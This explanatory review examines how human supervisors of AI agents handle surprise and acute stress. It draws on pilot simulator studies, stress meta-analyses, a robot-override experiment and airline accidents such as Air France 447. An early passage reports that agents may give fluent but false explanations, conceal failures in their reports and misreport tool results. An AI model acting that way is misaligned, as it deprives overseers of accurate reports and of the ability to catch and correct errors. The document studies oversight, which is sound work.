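Automation was already opaque in the 1990s, when pilots were asking why theirs had done something. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents make oversight harder in several ways.

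Nobody can list all the ways an AI agent might fail in advance. An autopilot has a limited number of modes, which pilots can study in a manual. AI agents work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so they can go wrong in ways that nobody has seen before. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that supervisors depend on recognising when a system is outside its competence, and that this is harder if its behaviour changes over time or its possible outputs are very varied. Supervisors are then less likely to have a suitable frame ready for making sense of a failure. Some may learn to expect almost anything from an agent, which would make them less surprised but no better at dealing with the failure.

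An agent's reasons are also hard to inspect. Many agents write out their reasoning, but Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that these accounts may not reflect what drove the agent's actions, and that agents' reports can conceal failures. When the developer asks why the billing code changed, the agent may give a fluent but false explanation. A developer who believes it will feel better while holding the wrong frame, and one who doubts it has to check the explanation as well as the code.

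Many of the errors look plausible. For example, an agent may use a real tool with the wrong settings or misreport what the tool returned. Such errors are less likely to cause stress at the time, but they can postpone it. If the developer approves the billing changes and later learns about the fault from an angry customer, the agent may already have built a week of other work on top of it.

Finally, agents often deliver a lot of work at once. A pilot can see an aircraft leave its course as it happens, but a developer may receive an hour's work spread over dozens of files. A single odd change then makes the developer doubt the rest, and they have to reconstruct what happened without having watched it. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed used to scroll through YouTube while a coding agent worked. The agent has usually stopped by the time the developer finds the problem,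 though, so the developer has more time than the pilot.

An AI's plausible errors are harder to notice, while its opaque reasons and unfamiliar failures are harder to explain. AI might therefore make stressful surprises rarer but harder to resolve. Experiments so far have not tested this inference.

People appraise a problem they have noticed in the same way when AI is involved, and supervisory work keeps its older weaknesses, such as complacency. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* cites research in which more automation improved routine performance and often lowered workload, but left people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation failed.

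### Unexpected failures in flight simulators

The best measurements of how people respond to unexpected machine behaviour come from flight simulators. Diarra and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kinney and O'Hare simulated an engine failure for 22 pilots, with or without warning. Compared with normal flight, the unexpected failure raised heart rate by about 9 beats per minute and widened the pilots' pupils. The expected failure had the same effects, but they were smaller. When the failure was unexpected, 45.5% of pilots crashed or tried to land on water, while none crashed when they expected it.

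In Landman's study, by contrast, heart rate responded about equally to a stressful event whether or not it was expected. Twenty airline pilots had to recover from an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift, once when they expected it and once when they did not. They rated the unexpected stall as more startling and more confusing, and they followed the recovery procedure less closely during it, although they had just had refresher training.

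The type of emergency might explain the conflicting results. A pilot who knows that an engine will fail can plan where to land, which removes much of the danger, but a stall requires urgent action even from a pilot who expects it. Being unprepared may therefore affect heart rate mainly when preparation would have made the situation safer. This explanation fits the argument that surprise causes stress by making people doubt that they can cope, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm it.

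Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate startle from surprise. They put 26 professional pilots through eight short flights in a moving simulator. In six of the flights something went wrong or startling happened, such as a lightning strike or a display going black. While flying, the pilots heard a series of numbers and clicked once for odd and twice for even. Afterwards they rated their startle and surprise from 1 to 5. These are the average results for five of the flights, with the delay measured against each pilot's response time on the runway:

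| Event | Surprise | Startle | Delay in responding to numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 4.0 | 2.8 | 460 ms |
| False stall alarm | 4.3 | 2.9 | 290 ms |
| Main flight display goes black | 3.9 | 2.1 | 170 ms |
| Lightning strike | 3.4 | 3.3 | 120 ms |
| Normal take-off | 1.9 | 1.2 | 130 ms |

The black display and the false alarm are unexpected machine outputs in the strict sense. Pilots found both surprising, but on average did not agree that either had startled them. The startle questionnaire also asked whether the event had frightened or angered them, made their heart pound, or caused stress or frustration, so a low score suggests little acute stress. The black display scored especially low, perhaps because pilots still had a backup display and a view out of the window, which made the failure easy to cope with.

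After allowing for differences between pilots and between flights, Chen and colleagues found that each extra point on the startle rating was associated with a delay 49 milliseconds longer. Surprise had no separate association with delay, and neither rating was related to accuracy. However, pilots gave their ratings after each flight, so those who struggled may have remembered being more startled. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the events may have been too simple to require much rethinking. Pilots could see within seconds that a display had gone black, but finding out why an AI agent rewrote the billing code might take an hour.

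The pilots' delay depended more on the task they faced than on how startled they were. The longest delay came after the engine failure, when they had to steer against the pull of the remaining engine. The lightning strike was the most startling event, but it slowed them no more than a normal take-off did, and its effect soon passed.

In a smaller study reported in *FOCUS*, Duchevet, Vo and colleagues (2024) had five pilots fly an Airbus A320 simulator through a lightning strike that also disconnected the automatic systems. On scales from 1 to 10, the pilots rated their startle at 7.0 and their surprise at 7.6 on average. Recordings of their bodies and faces confirmed that they had reacted, and one pilot's skin conductance, a measure of sweating, rose after the strike. Because the autopilot failed at the same time as the flash and bang, these reactions can't be attributed to the autopilot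 failure alone.

### Robots, AI teammates and Copilot

Few experiments have measured people's bodily responses while they worked with AI, and most of these did not make the AI behave unexpectedly. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three steered a virtual spacecraft through rings, with each member controlling one kind of movement. Ten teams had three people. In another 12, two people worked with "Alice", an experimenter with an altered voice whom they believed to be an advanced AI.

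The teams with Alice got through fewer rings. Their members had wider pupils, blinked more and operated their controls more often. Qin and colleagues interpret these differences as signs of higher arousal and either lower engagement or a heavier mental load. Trust in Alice rose over the three sessions, but the gap in performance remained.

Arousal is not the same as stress, and pupils also widen with mental effort. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Alice was an expert at the task while the third member of each all-human team was a beginner, and different people took part in each kind of team. More importantly for supervision, Alice was trained to behave consistently, so the results may show what it is like to work with a supposed machine, but not how people react when it does something baffling.

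Research with robots has a different problem, because a robot can hit people. *SRL Proxemics* (2026) measured skin conductance in people working with extra robotic limbs close to their bodies. Skin conductance rose most when a limb approached, and less when a limb handed something over, gave support or withdrew. In those three milder situations, the response did not differ significantly between a robot that acted with high autonomy and one that followed rules the participants had written. Participants should have found their own rules more predictable, so closeness seems to have mattered more than predictability.

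Bodily measures can also give different results. In *Breaking Players' expectations* (2025), a study of the coherence and consistency of computer-game characters, the size of players' skin-conductance responses differed between groups, but their average heart rate did not. The difference in skin conductance was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation. Responses were weaker in the second session, so people may get used to such encounters.

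*Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) tested a current kind of AI, Microsoft's assistant Copilot, and found no significant changes in heart rate, heart-rate variability or skin conductance when people did desk tasks with and without it. Ordinary AI use may not be stressful. But the study did not compare responses to normal and inexplicable answers, so it does not show whether an unexpected output raises stress.

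Dissanayake and colleagues came closest to the right design. They recorded heart signals and gaze while the same people dealt with correct code, hidden defects and visible failures, but their main conclusions are about what people noticed and how confident they were. Even a visible failure in such a study is much milder than one at work, because no customers depend on the code.

### From the cockpit to the desk

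Most of the evidence that unexpected failures can be stressful comes from pilots, whose work differs from desk review in relevant ways. Pilots may have seconds to act and may die if they fail. They cannot pause the aircraft, and they often have to fly it by hand while working out what went wrong. A developer reading an agent's proposed changes faces none of this and can usually take a break before replying.

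Like other laboratory studies, simulator experiments can't make people feel they are in real danger, and Landman points out that the pilots know something is likely to happen. A developer at work has no such warning, so an unexpected output may surprise them more than a simulated event surprises a pilot, though the threat is usually smaller than in a real aircraft. Pilots' heart rates therefore can't be converted into an estimate for office workers.

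Effects on understanding probably transfer to AI supervision better than effects on the heart do. The pilots in Landman's study followed a procedure less closely when they weren't expecting to need it, even though they had just practised it. Misleading expectations also made people misread a simple instrument. Neither result obviously depends on being in an aircraft, so a developer with the wrong idea of what an agent is doing could similarly misread its log.

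Experience may protect AI supervisors less than it protects pilots. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, pilots with more flying hours were slowed less by the events, with a correlation of about −0.6, although age and experience were too closely related to separate their effects. The pilots averaged about 8,600 flying hours. Few people have supervised AI agents for nearly that long, and updates can change how an agent behaves. Experience of the work itself should stay useful for longer, because someone who knows the billing code well can judge a strange change to it whichever agent made it.

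"Supervising AI" also covers very different jobs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish time-critical oversight, such as watching over autonomous vehicles, from slower oversight in medical or judicial decisions. The cockpit evidence applies best to time-critical work, some of which takes place at a desk. A developer who finds the billing changes before approving them has a puzzle to solve, but one who learns that the agent is charging customers twice, and doesn't know how to stop it, is in a position much more like the pilot's.

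## When a short burst of stress helps and when it harms

A developer who finds that an agent has rewritten the billing code may feel alarmed and then work better than they have all day. Another may reread the same file six times. On the popular inverted-U curve, the second developer has passed the level of arousal at which performance peaks, though the experiment people usually cite for the curve used mice and measured electric shocks rather than arousal.

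### From forty mice to a law of performance

Yerkes and Dodson (1908), in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, tested how the strength of a shock affects the speed of learning. Each of their 40 mice had to choose between a white box and a black one, and got a shock if it started to enter the black one. Each mouse had ten tries every morning until it went three days without a mistake. Yerkes and Dodson gave different mice shocks of different strengths, and made the task easier or harder by changing how much the boxes differed in brightness.

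| Task | Shock strengths tried | Mice at each strength | Strength at which mice learned fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 4 | 420 units, the strongest |
| Medium | 3 | 4 | 300 units, the middle one |
| Hard | 4 | 2 | 195 units, near the weak end |

Yerkes and Dodson expected mice to learn faster as shocks got stronger, until the shocks became injurious. This was roughly true of the easy task, where they stopped at the strongest shock they thought safe. Only the medium and hard tasks produced an inverted U, and the curve for the hard task came from two mice at each shock strength.

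Nobody measured how aroused the mice were, and arousal may not explain the results. With the weakest shock on the medium task, only one mouse in four had learned to avoid the black box after 20 days. Yerkes and Dodson concluded that the shock was too weak to give the mice an adequate motive. Even an alert mouse will enter a box it has no reason to avoid. Mice that got strong shocks chose as quickly as the others but less carefully.

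Over the following decades, psychologists replaced the shock with motivation, arousal, anxiety or stress, and the speed of learning with performance in general. Donald Hebb drew a similar curve for arousal in 1955, and textbooks later presented such curves as the Yerkes–Dodson law. Critics have objected to calling this relationship a law. Corbett titled a 2015 article on work stress *From law to folklore*, and The Learning Scientists' *Yerkes-Dodson* describes the law as "lore" and advises teachers to check what happens in their own classrooms instead of relying on a textbook.

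Researchers who invoke the inverted-U curve seldom measure arousal, so they can make the curve fit almost any result. They can say that people started below the peak if stress improved performance, went past it if stress worsened performance, or moved from one side to the other if nothing changed. The peak is also supposed to come at lower arousal for harder tasks, which makes the curve even easier to fit. A proper test needs at least three measured levels of arousal and a prediction, made in advance, of where the peak will be.

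The mouse experiments do support the narrower claim that a stressor's effect depends on the task. It is therefore more useful to ask which of a supervisor's mental abilities stress helps or harms than to look for one ideal level of arousal.

### Effects on memory, switching and self-control

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants. It covered working memory, cognitive flexibility (the ability to shift between rules or ways of thinking), and two kinds of inhibition. Response inhibition means holding back an action, and cognitive inhibition means attending selectively and ignoring distractions.

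They expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between stressed and unstressed people in standard deviations. A positive value means that stress helped. The last column of this table translates *g* into the number of unstressed people out of 100 whom the average stressed person would outperform, assuming that scores follow a bell curve:

| Ability | Example in supervising agents | *g* | 95% confidence interval | Outperforms, out of 100 |
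|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Remembering what each agent is doing | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 | 42 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Changing to another agent's problem | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 | 38 |
| Response inhibition | Not clicking "approve" out of habit | +0.30 | 0.02 to 0.57 | 62 |
| Selective attention | Ignoring irrelevant messages | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 | 42 |

These effects are modest, and most stressed people would still perform within the normal range. The evidence is also uneven, with 34 studies on working memory but only six on flexibility.

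Stress harmed working memory mainly when people had a lot to remember. The effect was −0.30 in demanding tasks, such as comparing each item with the one three steps earlier, and −0.05 in easier ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Keeping track of three half-finished jobs, as a developer might, is probably closer to the demanding tasks.

More severe stressors did more harm to working memory. Shields and colleagues rated severity from 0 (such as a stressful video) to 4 (such as an hour as a mock prisoner of war). Each one-point increase worsened the effect by about 0.13 standard deviations, or roughly half a standard deviation across the whole scale. Because they fitted a straight line, their analysis could not show whether a moderate level of stress helps.

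Experiments that controlled better for factors such as illness, medication and smoking found that stress did more harm to working memory and flexibility, so sloppy methods are less likely to have produced the effect. Stress seemed to harm working memory more in men, but this difference disappeared once Shields and colleagues accounted for the quality of the controls.

Cortisol did not explain the results. Studies in which stress raised cortisol more did not find larger effects on working memory or inhibition. Cortisol given as a drug did not change flexibility or selective attention. It impaired working memory at first but improved it later, whereas the harm from stress grew as more time passed after the stress began.

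Shields and colleagues left dual-task experiments out of their pooled figures because these tasks require working memory and flexibility at once. Supervising several agents also requires both, so the figures exclude the laboratory task most like it.

### The dispute over response inhibition

The one benefit in the analysis, for response inhibition, depends on how the tasks are classified. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a commentary with the same main title as the analysis, objected to several of the classifications. Four of the studies used a test in which people press a key for every digit except one. Shields and colleagues had counted it as a test of selective attention, but Dang argued that it obviously requires people to hold back a response. Moving those four studies to the response inhibition category almost eliminated the benefit.

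Dang also questioned the evidence that stress harms selective attention. Some of it came from tests in which people repeated a list of numbers in order, which Dang considered tests of memory, and some came from tests of simple reaction time. Removing these left only four studies, and Dang had doubts about two of them. The other two found small effects in opposite directions.

In *Response*, Shields (2017) defended classifying the digit test as a test of attention rather than response inhibition. The test shows nine digits equally often, so the main difficulty is staying attentive, and people's scores correlate with other tests of attention but not with classic tests of response inhibition. Shields also found that stress had a similar effect on the digit test (*g* = −0.29) and other tests of attention (−0.18), but the opposite effect on tests of response inhibition (+0.30).

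The correlations are a better argument for how to group the tasks than the effect of stress is. Grouping tasks by whether stress helped is partly circular, because it will naturally produce one group in which stress helps. Shields nevertheless agreed with Dang that the effect of stress on inhibition was still unsettled.

Roos and colleagues raised further objections in 2017. They argued that the Stroop test might belong with selective attention. They also doubted that Chajut and Algom's experiment, which had the largest sample and the largest benefit in its group, had put people under social stress. Shields and Yonelinas, in *Balancing precision with inclusivity in meta-analyses*, replied that its participants had expected to be able to compare their scores with other people's. They then recalculated the benefit without the disputed studies. These are the competing estimates:

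| Studies counted as response inhibition | *g* | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| The original six | 0.30 | 0.041 |
| Without Chajut and Algom | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Without any Stroop test | 0.19 | 0.069 |
| Dang's ten | 0.06 | 0.611 |

Shields and Yonelinas are right that no single study produced the benefit. But the benefit is smaller in every alternative analysis, and only four studies remain when those that used the Stroop test are excluded.

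Roos and colleagues also wanted proof that each stressor had raised cortisol. Shields and Yonelinas answered that some people respond to stress without a rise in cortisol, and that some researchers cannot afford to measure it. Studies that had confirmed a rise found much the same effects as those that had not.

The objections about timing matter more for supervision, because a supervisor has to deal with a failing agent while the stress is still going on. Stressors vary in length, so a test 20 minutes after the start may come during one stressor and well after another. When Shields and Yonelinas adjusted for the time since the stressor ended, the harm to working memory still increased with the time since it began. They had too few studies to compare performance during stress with performance afterwards.

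Later results have not established that stress helps. Schwabe and colleagues had found in 2013 that stress improved stopping, but Roos and colleagues found in 2017 that it made people worse on the same kind of task. Shields and Yonelinas could not explain the difference. The much larger 2026 trial by Weckesser and colleagues also found impairment. However, *Acute stress enhanced healthy young males inhibitory control* reports fewer errors among stressed men on a task that required them to approach unpleasant scenes. The paper attributes this to better self-control, because stress had not changed how much the men wanted to approach or avoid the scenes.

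Stress is therefore not a reliable safeguard against a supervisor approving something too quickly. There is stronger evidence that it makes a demanding set of facts harder to keep in mind.

### Faster switching and quicker decisions

Stress sometimes seems to help people switch between tasks. Morava, Tari and colleagues (2023), in *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, tested 40 young adults before and after a stressful speech and mental arithmetic. Participants had to look towards a dot that flashed to one side if they saw a green cross, and the same distance the other way if they saw a red one. The rule changed after every second trial. People are usually slower to look towards the dot if they have just looked away from one, and this delay is called the switch cost.

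People showed a clear switch cost before the speech but no reliable one straight afterwards. The switch cost returned in a third session, about 55 minutes after the stress ended, whether people had spent part of the interval cycling or sitting still. Morava and colleagues had predicted that stress would make switching worse. They suggest that the stress instead made people more engaged and helped them let go of the previous rule.

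Practice alone doesn't easily explain why the drop in performance disappeared, because it later came back. But everyone gave the speech, so there was no unstressed group to show how the drop would have changed without the stress. The statistical evidence that it had disappeared was also weak. Participants' heart rates returned to normal within about ten minutes of the speech, so much of the 17-minute test measured the aftermath of stress.

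Results from other experiments on flexibility conflict. Morava and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gabrys and colleagues in which stressed people made fewer errors from sticking to an old card-sorting rule. They also cite a 2017 experiment by Goldfarb and colleagues as evidence of a benefit, although its title links higher cortisol to better updating but *worse* switching. *Acute Stress Attenuates Cognitive Flexibility in Males Only* (2018) reports a loss of flexibility in men but not in women. Stress may help people drop information that has become irrelevant while making it harder to alternate between things that all still matter. If so, it would help a developer who has to abandon a wrong explanation, but not one who has to keep switching between three agents.

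In Morava's task, people also knew when the next switch would come and had only two rules to follow. A supervisor often has to notice that a switch is needed and then remember what state the other job was in.

Narrowing can also help decisions by saving time. In 1997, Johnston, Driskell and Salas found that in a simulated naval task, people who decided quickly from selected information did better than those who deliberated exhaustively.

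Whether quick or thorough checks work better depends on the time available, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose three alerts arrive together. A quick check takes one minute and is right 80% of the time, while a thorough check takes four minutes and is right 95% of the time. If all three decisions are due within six minutes, a supervisor who checks quickly can expect to get 2.4 right (3 × 0.80). One who checks thoroughly has time for only one check and can expect to get 0.95 right, not counting guesses. With 12 minutes, the thorough supervisor can check all three alerts and expect to get 2.85 right, more than the quick supervisor's 2.4.

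The naval result supports selective decision-making as a strategy, which people can use while calm. It doesn't show that stress makes people select the right information. People can also accept an AI's suggestion quickly for the wrong reasons. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people followed AI advice less blindly when they had enough time to consider it.

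Speed can carry another risk. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* describes a meta-analysis of decisions under uncertainty in which stress significantly affected decisions only where pursuing rewards and taking risks was a disadvantage. A developer under stress might, for example, try a fix that could restore the service at once but could also destroy the remaining data. This example is an extrapolation from laboratory choices, most of which have much smaller consequences.

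### Challenge, threat and experience

The appraisal model predicts that the same emergency will help one person and harm another, depending on whether they think they can cope. Hou and colleagues, who interviewed 25 emergency medical workers in the United States, summarise the evidence as showing that situations people see as a challenge can mobilise attention and physical skill, while those they see as a threat tend to impair working memory, recall and the organisation of the whole task.

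It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from the appraisal itself. People who think they can cope are often more skilled or better equipped, so they might do better even if something shook their confidence. To isolate the effect of appraisal, researchers would have to give equally skilled people different reasons for confidence before the same emergency, for example by telling only half of them that a backup exists.

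Someone who feels confident of coping can still be wrong about a particular decision. *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out* (2015) reports that stress makes people worse at telling their correct decisions from their mistakes. A developer who sees the billing fault as a challenge may work well on it but misjudge whether the repair succeeded.

Experience may affect both appraisal and performance. Hammerton and Tickner found that parachutists did worse on a tracking task before a jump only if they were less experienced, which is evidence that familiarity with a danger protects people. The task had nothing to do with parachuting, so better jumping technique is unlikely to explain the result. However, men who found jumping unbearable may have left before gaining much experience, in which case the experienced group would have been calmer from the start.

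Hou and colleagues describe a study in which LeBlanc and colleagues put paramedics under high stress during a simulated cardiac emergency. The paramedics still carried out the well-rehearsed actions on a checklist, but observers rated their overall performance lower, they communicated less well, and they remembered less about the case afterwards. The workers whom Hou and colleagues interviewed similarly spoke of "falling to the level of training".

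A supervisor's work could break down in the same way. The developer might restore the billing code perfectly but forget to tell the payments team, then give a muddled account of which agent made which change. A test that checked only whether the developer completed the restoration steps would show no harm.

One possible reason practised actions survive stress is that it makes people rely more on habit. *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* (2025) tested this idea in two experiments, one using a stressful speech and the other using ice water and social pressure. The experimenters trained people with rewards and punishments to respond in certain ways, then checked whether those responses interfered with new instructions. They found no evidence that stress increased the influence of habit. But people had only just learned these responses, which makes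 them a poor substitute for a procedure that a paramedic has rehearsed for years.

Another possible reason is that a practised procedure needs little working memory. Shields and colleagues found that stress did little harm when people had little to remember. That fits this explanation, but none of the experiments tested it directly in paramedics.

Someone who supervises AI can have experience of emergencies without having practised the response, or the reverse. A developer who has been through many outages may stay calm but not know how to stop a new agent. Another may have rehearsed the stop procedure every month but never faced a real failure. The findings on parachutists suggest that the first developer would be better at staying composed, and those on paramedics suggest that the second would be better at carrying out the procedure.

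### Conditions that favour benefit or harm

Whether acute stress helps a supervisor probably depends on what the job requires at that moment. The evidence points to four conditions, but none of it comes from people supervising AI agents:

| Condition | Favours benefit | Favours harm | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant sources | One | Several | Laboratories have tested both sides, mostly with noise or other mild stressors |
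| Response | Practised | Depends on a new diagnosis | Simulations show practised steps surviving; the harm to diagnosis is mostly an inference |
| Appraisal | Confident of coping | Doubtful of coping | Research links appraisal to performance, but often cannot separate it from skill |
| Time course | Ends quickly | Threat persists | Mostly an inference from tests after stress |

How much harm narrowed attention does depends on how many sources are relevant. If only one agent can do any damage, concentrating on it is safe and may help. If several can, the supervisor watches one more closely but goes longer between looks at the others, as in the earlier example of six displays. A supervisor can also misjudge how many sources matter, and may find out only after one of them fails.

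The kind of response matters because diagnosis often requires comparing evidence and giving up an explanation that no longer fits. This depends on working memory and flexibility, the two abilities for which Shields and colleagues' analysis found more consistent evidence of harm from stress. An expert who recognises a familiar pattern needs less of either, so the same fault can require a new diagnosis from one supervisor and a practised response from another.

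Confidence can't replace these conditions. A developer who is confident but wrong may move quickly and ignore the evidence, and staying calm won't reveal an error in an agent whose output nobody is checking. A developer's doubts are sometimes correct, and the right response may be to stop every agent and ask for help.

A burst of stress may help the developer drop everything else and act if the billing agent is the only one running, the developer knows how to stop it, and a tested backup is ready. If two other agents are changing the same customer records and nobody knows which agent caused the fault, stress may still make the developer work harder on the billing agent, but that could be the wrong place to look. Incidents usually mix these conditions, as when a familiar fault occurs in one of five agents, and nobody has measured how much weight each condition should get.

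### How intense the stress is and how long it lasts

People often speak of a "little" stress without saying whether they mean mild or brief. A supervisor may be terrified for two minutes until a rollback works, or mildly worried for an hour about whether it will.

Shields and colleagues' analysis gives fairly direct evidence that more severe stressors impair working memory more. They may also impair flexibility more, but six studies are too few to establish this. Some of the most severe stressors also lasted the longest, such as 90 minutes of cooling to lower body temperature, so part of the apparent effect of intensity could come from duration.

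There is less evidence on duration. The finding that working memory gets worse with time since the stress began concerns when people were tested, not how long their stress lasted. Someone tested 40 minutes after a ten-minute speech has spent most of that time recovering, while a supervisor still dealing with a fault after 40 minutes has had no time to recover.

*Memory Under Stress* describes a fast and a slow effect of cortisol-like hormones. The fast effect seems to strengthen the effects of noradrenaline and similar chemicals, while the slow effect seems to do the opposite. The slow effect may improve control after the stressor has passed, much as in the network account. But this theory is about recovery, and it doesn't imply that someone under continuing threat will improve.

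Researchers could separate the effects of intensity and duration by exposing supervisors to a mild or severe threat for either five or forty minutes. They would need to test people during and after the threat, and have some watch one agent and others several. Without such an experiment, there is no basis for telling supervisors that stress helps for a certain number of minutes and then harms.

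## Narrowed attention in cockpits and control rooms

Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, had people operate a real robot, made it act against the operator's wishes, and recorded heart rate and gaze. Their task was much closer to supervising a machine that suddenly does something unwanted than naming colours or classifying digits is.

### A robot that heads for home

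The 23 participants, all French defence staff, sat in a closed room while a ground robot drove around outside. Their screen showed video from the robot's camera, a map, the battery level, the current stage of the mission, and whether the robot was driving itself. The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot searched for a target on its own, and the participant then steered it by joystick to read a short message on each side of the target.

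During this last step, an experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot started back to base. The battery icon turned orange with a message below it, the word "Supervised" flashed twice, and the mission stage changed to "Back to base". Participants had learned what these signs meant, had practised the situation once, and knew that they should let the robot go immediately. But they could still override the robot with the joystick and keep working on the target.

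Eight of 12 participants did so. The robot's behaviour surprised them, but all eight said afterwards that they had not noticed the low battery or the other changes on the screen. The other four saw the problem quickly and let the robot leave.

Another 11 participants saw an explanation of the robot's behaviour when the battery event began. The video disappeared for one second, the explanation replaced it for three seconds, and the video then returned with the explanation on top for three more. The robot stood still throughout. All 11 understood what was happening, and ten let the robot go. The other participant knowingly carried on for 50 seconds, believing that enough power remained.

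| After the battery event | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Let the robot return | 4 of 12 | 10 of 11 |
| Heart rate above resting level, beats per minute | 11.5 | 1.6 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 91% | 60% |
| Areas looked at, on average | 4.7 | 7.8 |

If the help had made no difference, a gap this large in how many people let the robot go would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

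The people without help attended to one source and missed others that mattered, which is attentional narrowing. It is less clear that stress caused it. Before anything went wrong, both groups were already looking at the video more and switching between parts of the screen less with each stage, as reading a message through a camera requires. After the battery event, the group without help switched even less often, by about a third. The conflict with the robot therefore seems to have intensified a focus that the task had already produced, much as noise did in Hockey's experiments.

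The lower heart rate in the group with help is also ambiguous. Dehais and colleagues suggest that it reflects less stress, but most people in the other group were still struggling to steer a robot that kept starting to leave, while nearly everyone who got help had nothing left to do. The researchers asked participants what they had noticed but did not ask whether they felt threatened or able to cope.

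The help combined a blank display, an explanation and a stationary robot, so the experiment can't show which of them led people to let the robot go. In the first second, before the explanation appeared, nine of the 11 participants looked away from the blank area: five to the battery level, three to the stage of the mission and one to the map. Removing the video therefore probably shifted their gaze, though the explanation may have had more influence on their decision.

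People who supervise AI can get into the same kind of conflict. A coding agent might stop because it has reached a spending limit, and a developer absorbed in a bug might keep restarting it without reading the notice. The developer would see a screen like the one in the experiment, though most developers have more than a few minutes to find out why the agent stopped.

### The errors in 12 airline accidents

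Accidents involve real danger, but investigators can only reconstruct what the crew attended to. As part of their NASA review, Dismukes and colleagues analysed 12 airline accidents in which they judged that even very experienced pilots would have found the situation stressful. Two of them separately read each official report and listed the crew's errors from the point where the flight became threatening. They then reconciled their lists and sorted the resulting 212 errors into eight categories:

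| Category | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation | 50 | Not recognising that the aircraft had stalled |
| Managing competing tasks | 36 | Talking to air traffic control with an engine-fire checklist unfinished |
| Omitting required actions | 36 | Not calling for the evacuation checklist in a burning aircraft |
| Communication | 30 | Saying "300 knots" without explaining that the engines needed that speed to restart |
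| Carrying out procedures | 23 | Switching off the emergency lights before the passengers were out |
| Decisions | 16 | Continuing to land when well to the right of the runway |
| Physical execution | 11 | Pressing the radio button by mistake |
| Acquiring information | 10 | Not considering an airport within reach after both engines had failed |

(The overview of the NASA review gives ten errors of physical execution, but the categories add up to 212 only with the 11 in its detailed table.)

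Some of the errors look like narrowed attention, although it is not one of the categories. On a Boeing 747 over the Pacific, the captain concentrated on an engine that would not accelerate and left the autopilot on. The autopilot gradually reached the limit of its ability to keep the aircraft straight and level, and the captain did not notice the control wheel turning. When he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled steeply and went out of control. Another crew concentrated on a fault in the wing flaps, neglected the ice on their aircraft and let it stall during the approach.

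Narrowed attention explains other errors less well. During an emergency descent with a fire in the cargo hold, a flight engineer kept asking for an airport's three-letter code after colleagues had given it three times. The engineer was attending to the right thing but could not take in the answer. People can also misunderstand a situation after looking at all the relevant instruments, so the 50 errors of understanding can't all be counted as narrowing.

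Dismukes and colleagues think the small number of physical errors fits the idea that stress mainly disrupts attention and working memory, because flying by hand is so practised that it requires little of either. The study of paramedics found a similar pattern. However, the numbers are counts, not rates, so crews may have made few physical errors partly because they had fewer chances to make them than to misunderstand something.

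The analysis also could not separate the effects of stress from those of high workload, time pressure, uncertainty and unfamiliar situations, as Dismukes and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that this matters little for their purpose, which was to make crews less prone to error in emergencies that combine all of these. But it is a serious problem for the claim that stress narrows attention, because a calm crew with too much to do might have made many of the same errors.

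Knowing how a flight ended can also make an ordinary slip look important. Dismukes and colleagues note that experienced pilots make small errors on routine flights too, and that they knew of no systematic comparison between those errors and the ones in accidents. Their ideas about stress also influenced how they defined the categories, so the fit between those ideas and the pattern of errors is not very surprising.

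### Air France 447

One of the 12 accidents was the loss of Air France flight 447, whose crew made 20 of the 212 errors. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, published its findings in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the speed readings became unreliable, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot at the controls took over by hand and pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed from about 35,000 to 38,000 feet and lost speed. The other copilot, whose job was to monitor, recognised that they had "lost the speeds" and told his colleague several times to descend.

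The stall warning, which had already sounded briefly, started again 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and continued for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The pilot flying applied full thrust but kept raising the nose. Neither copilot mentioned the warning. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft would soon be falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. Nobody identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

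The BEA had recordings of the flight and of the pilots' voices, but no measurements of their stress or gaze. It inferred strong emotion from what they did and said. Its analysis suggests several explanations for most of the crew's behaviour, and only some of them involve narrowed attention:

| What happened | How narrowing could explain it | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot flying tried to level the wings but let the nose rise | His attention was on the roll, the speed or the messages | He had wanted to climb before the failure; he had little practice in flying by hand at this height |
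| The monitoring pilot did not respond to the stall warning | He was waiting anxiously for the captain and may not have taken in the sound | Another alert had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds; he may have doubted the warning |
| The pilot flying kept the nose up | He followed one display without checking it against others | That display called for a climb; he feared flying too fast; he may have thought the aircraft could not stall |
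| Nobody used the procedure for unreliable speed readings | Not obviously, since both copilots noticed that the readings were wrong | No message identified the fault; it had looked different in training |
| The captain did not identify the stall | Reading the instruments took up much of his attention | He had missed the start, and the warning kept stopping and starting |

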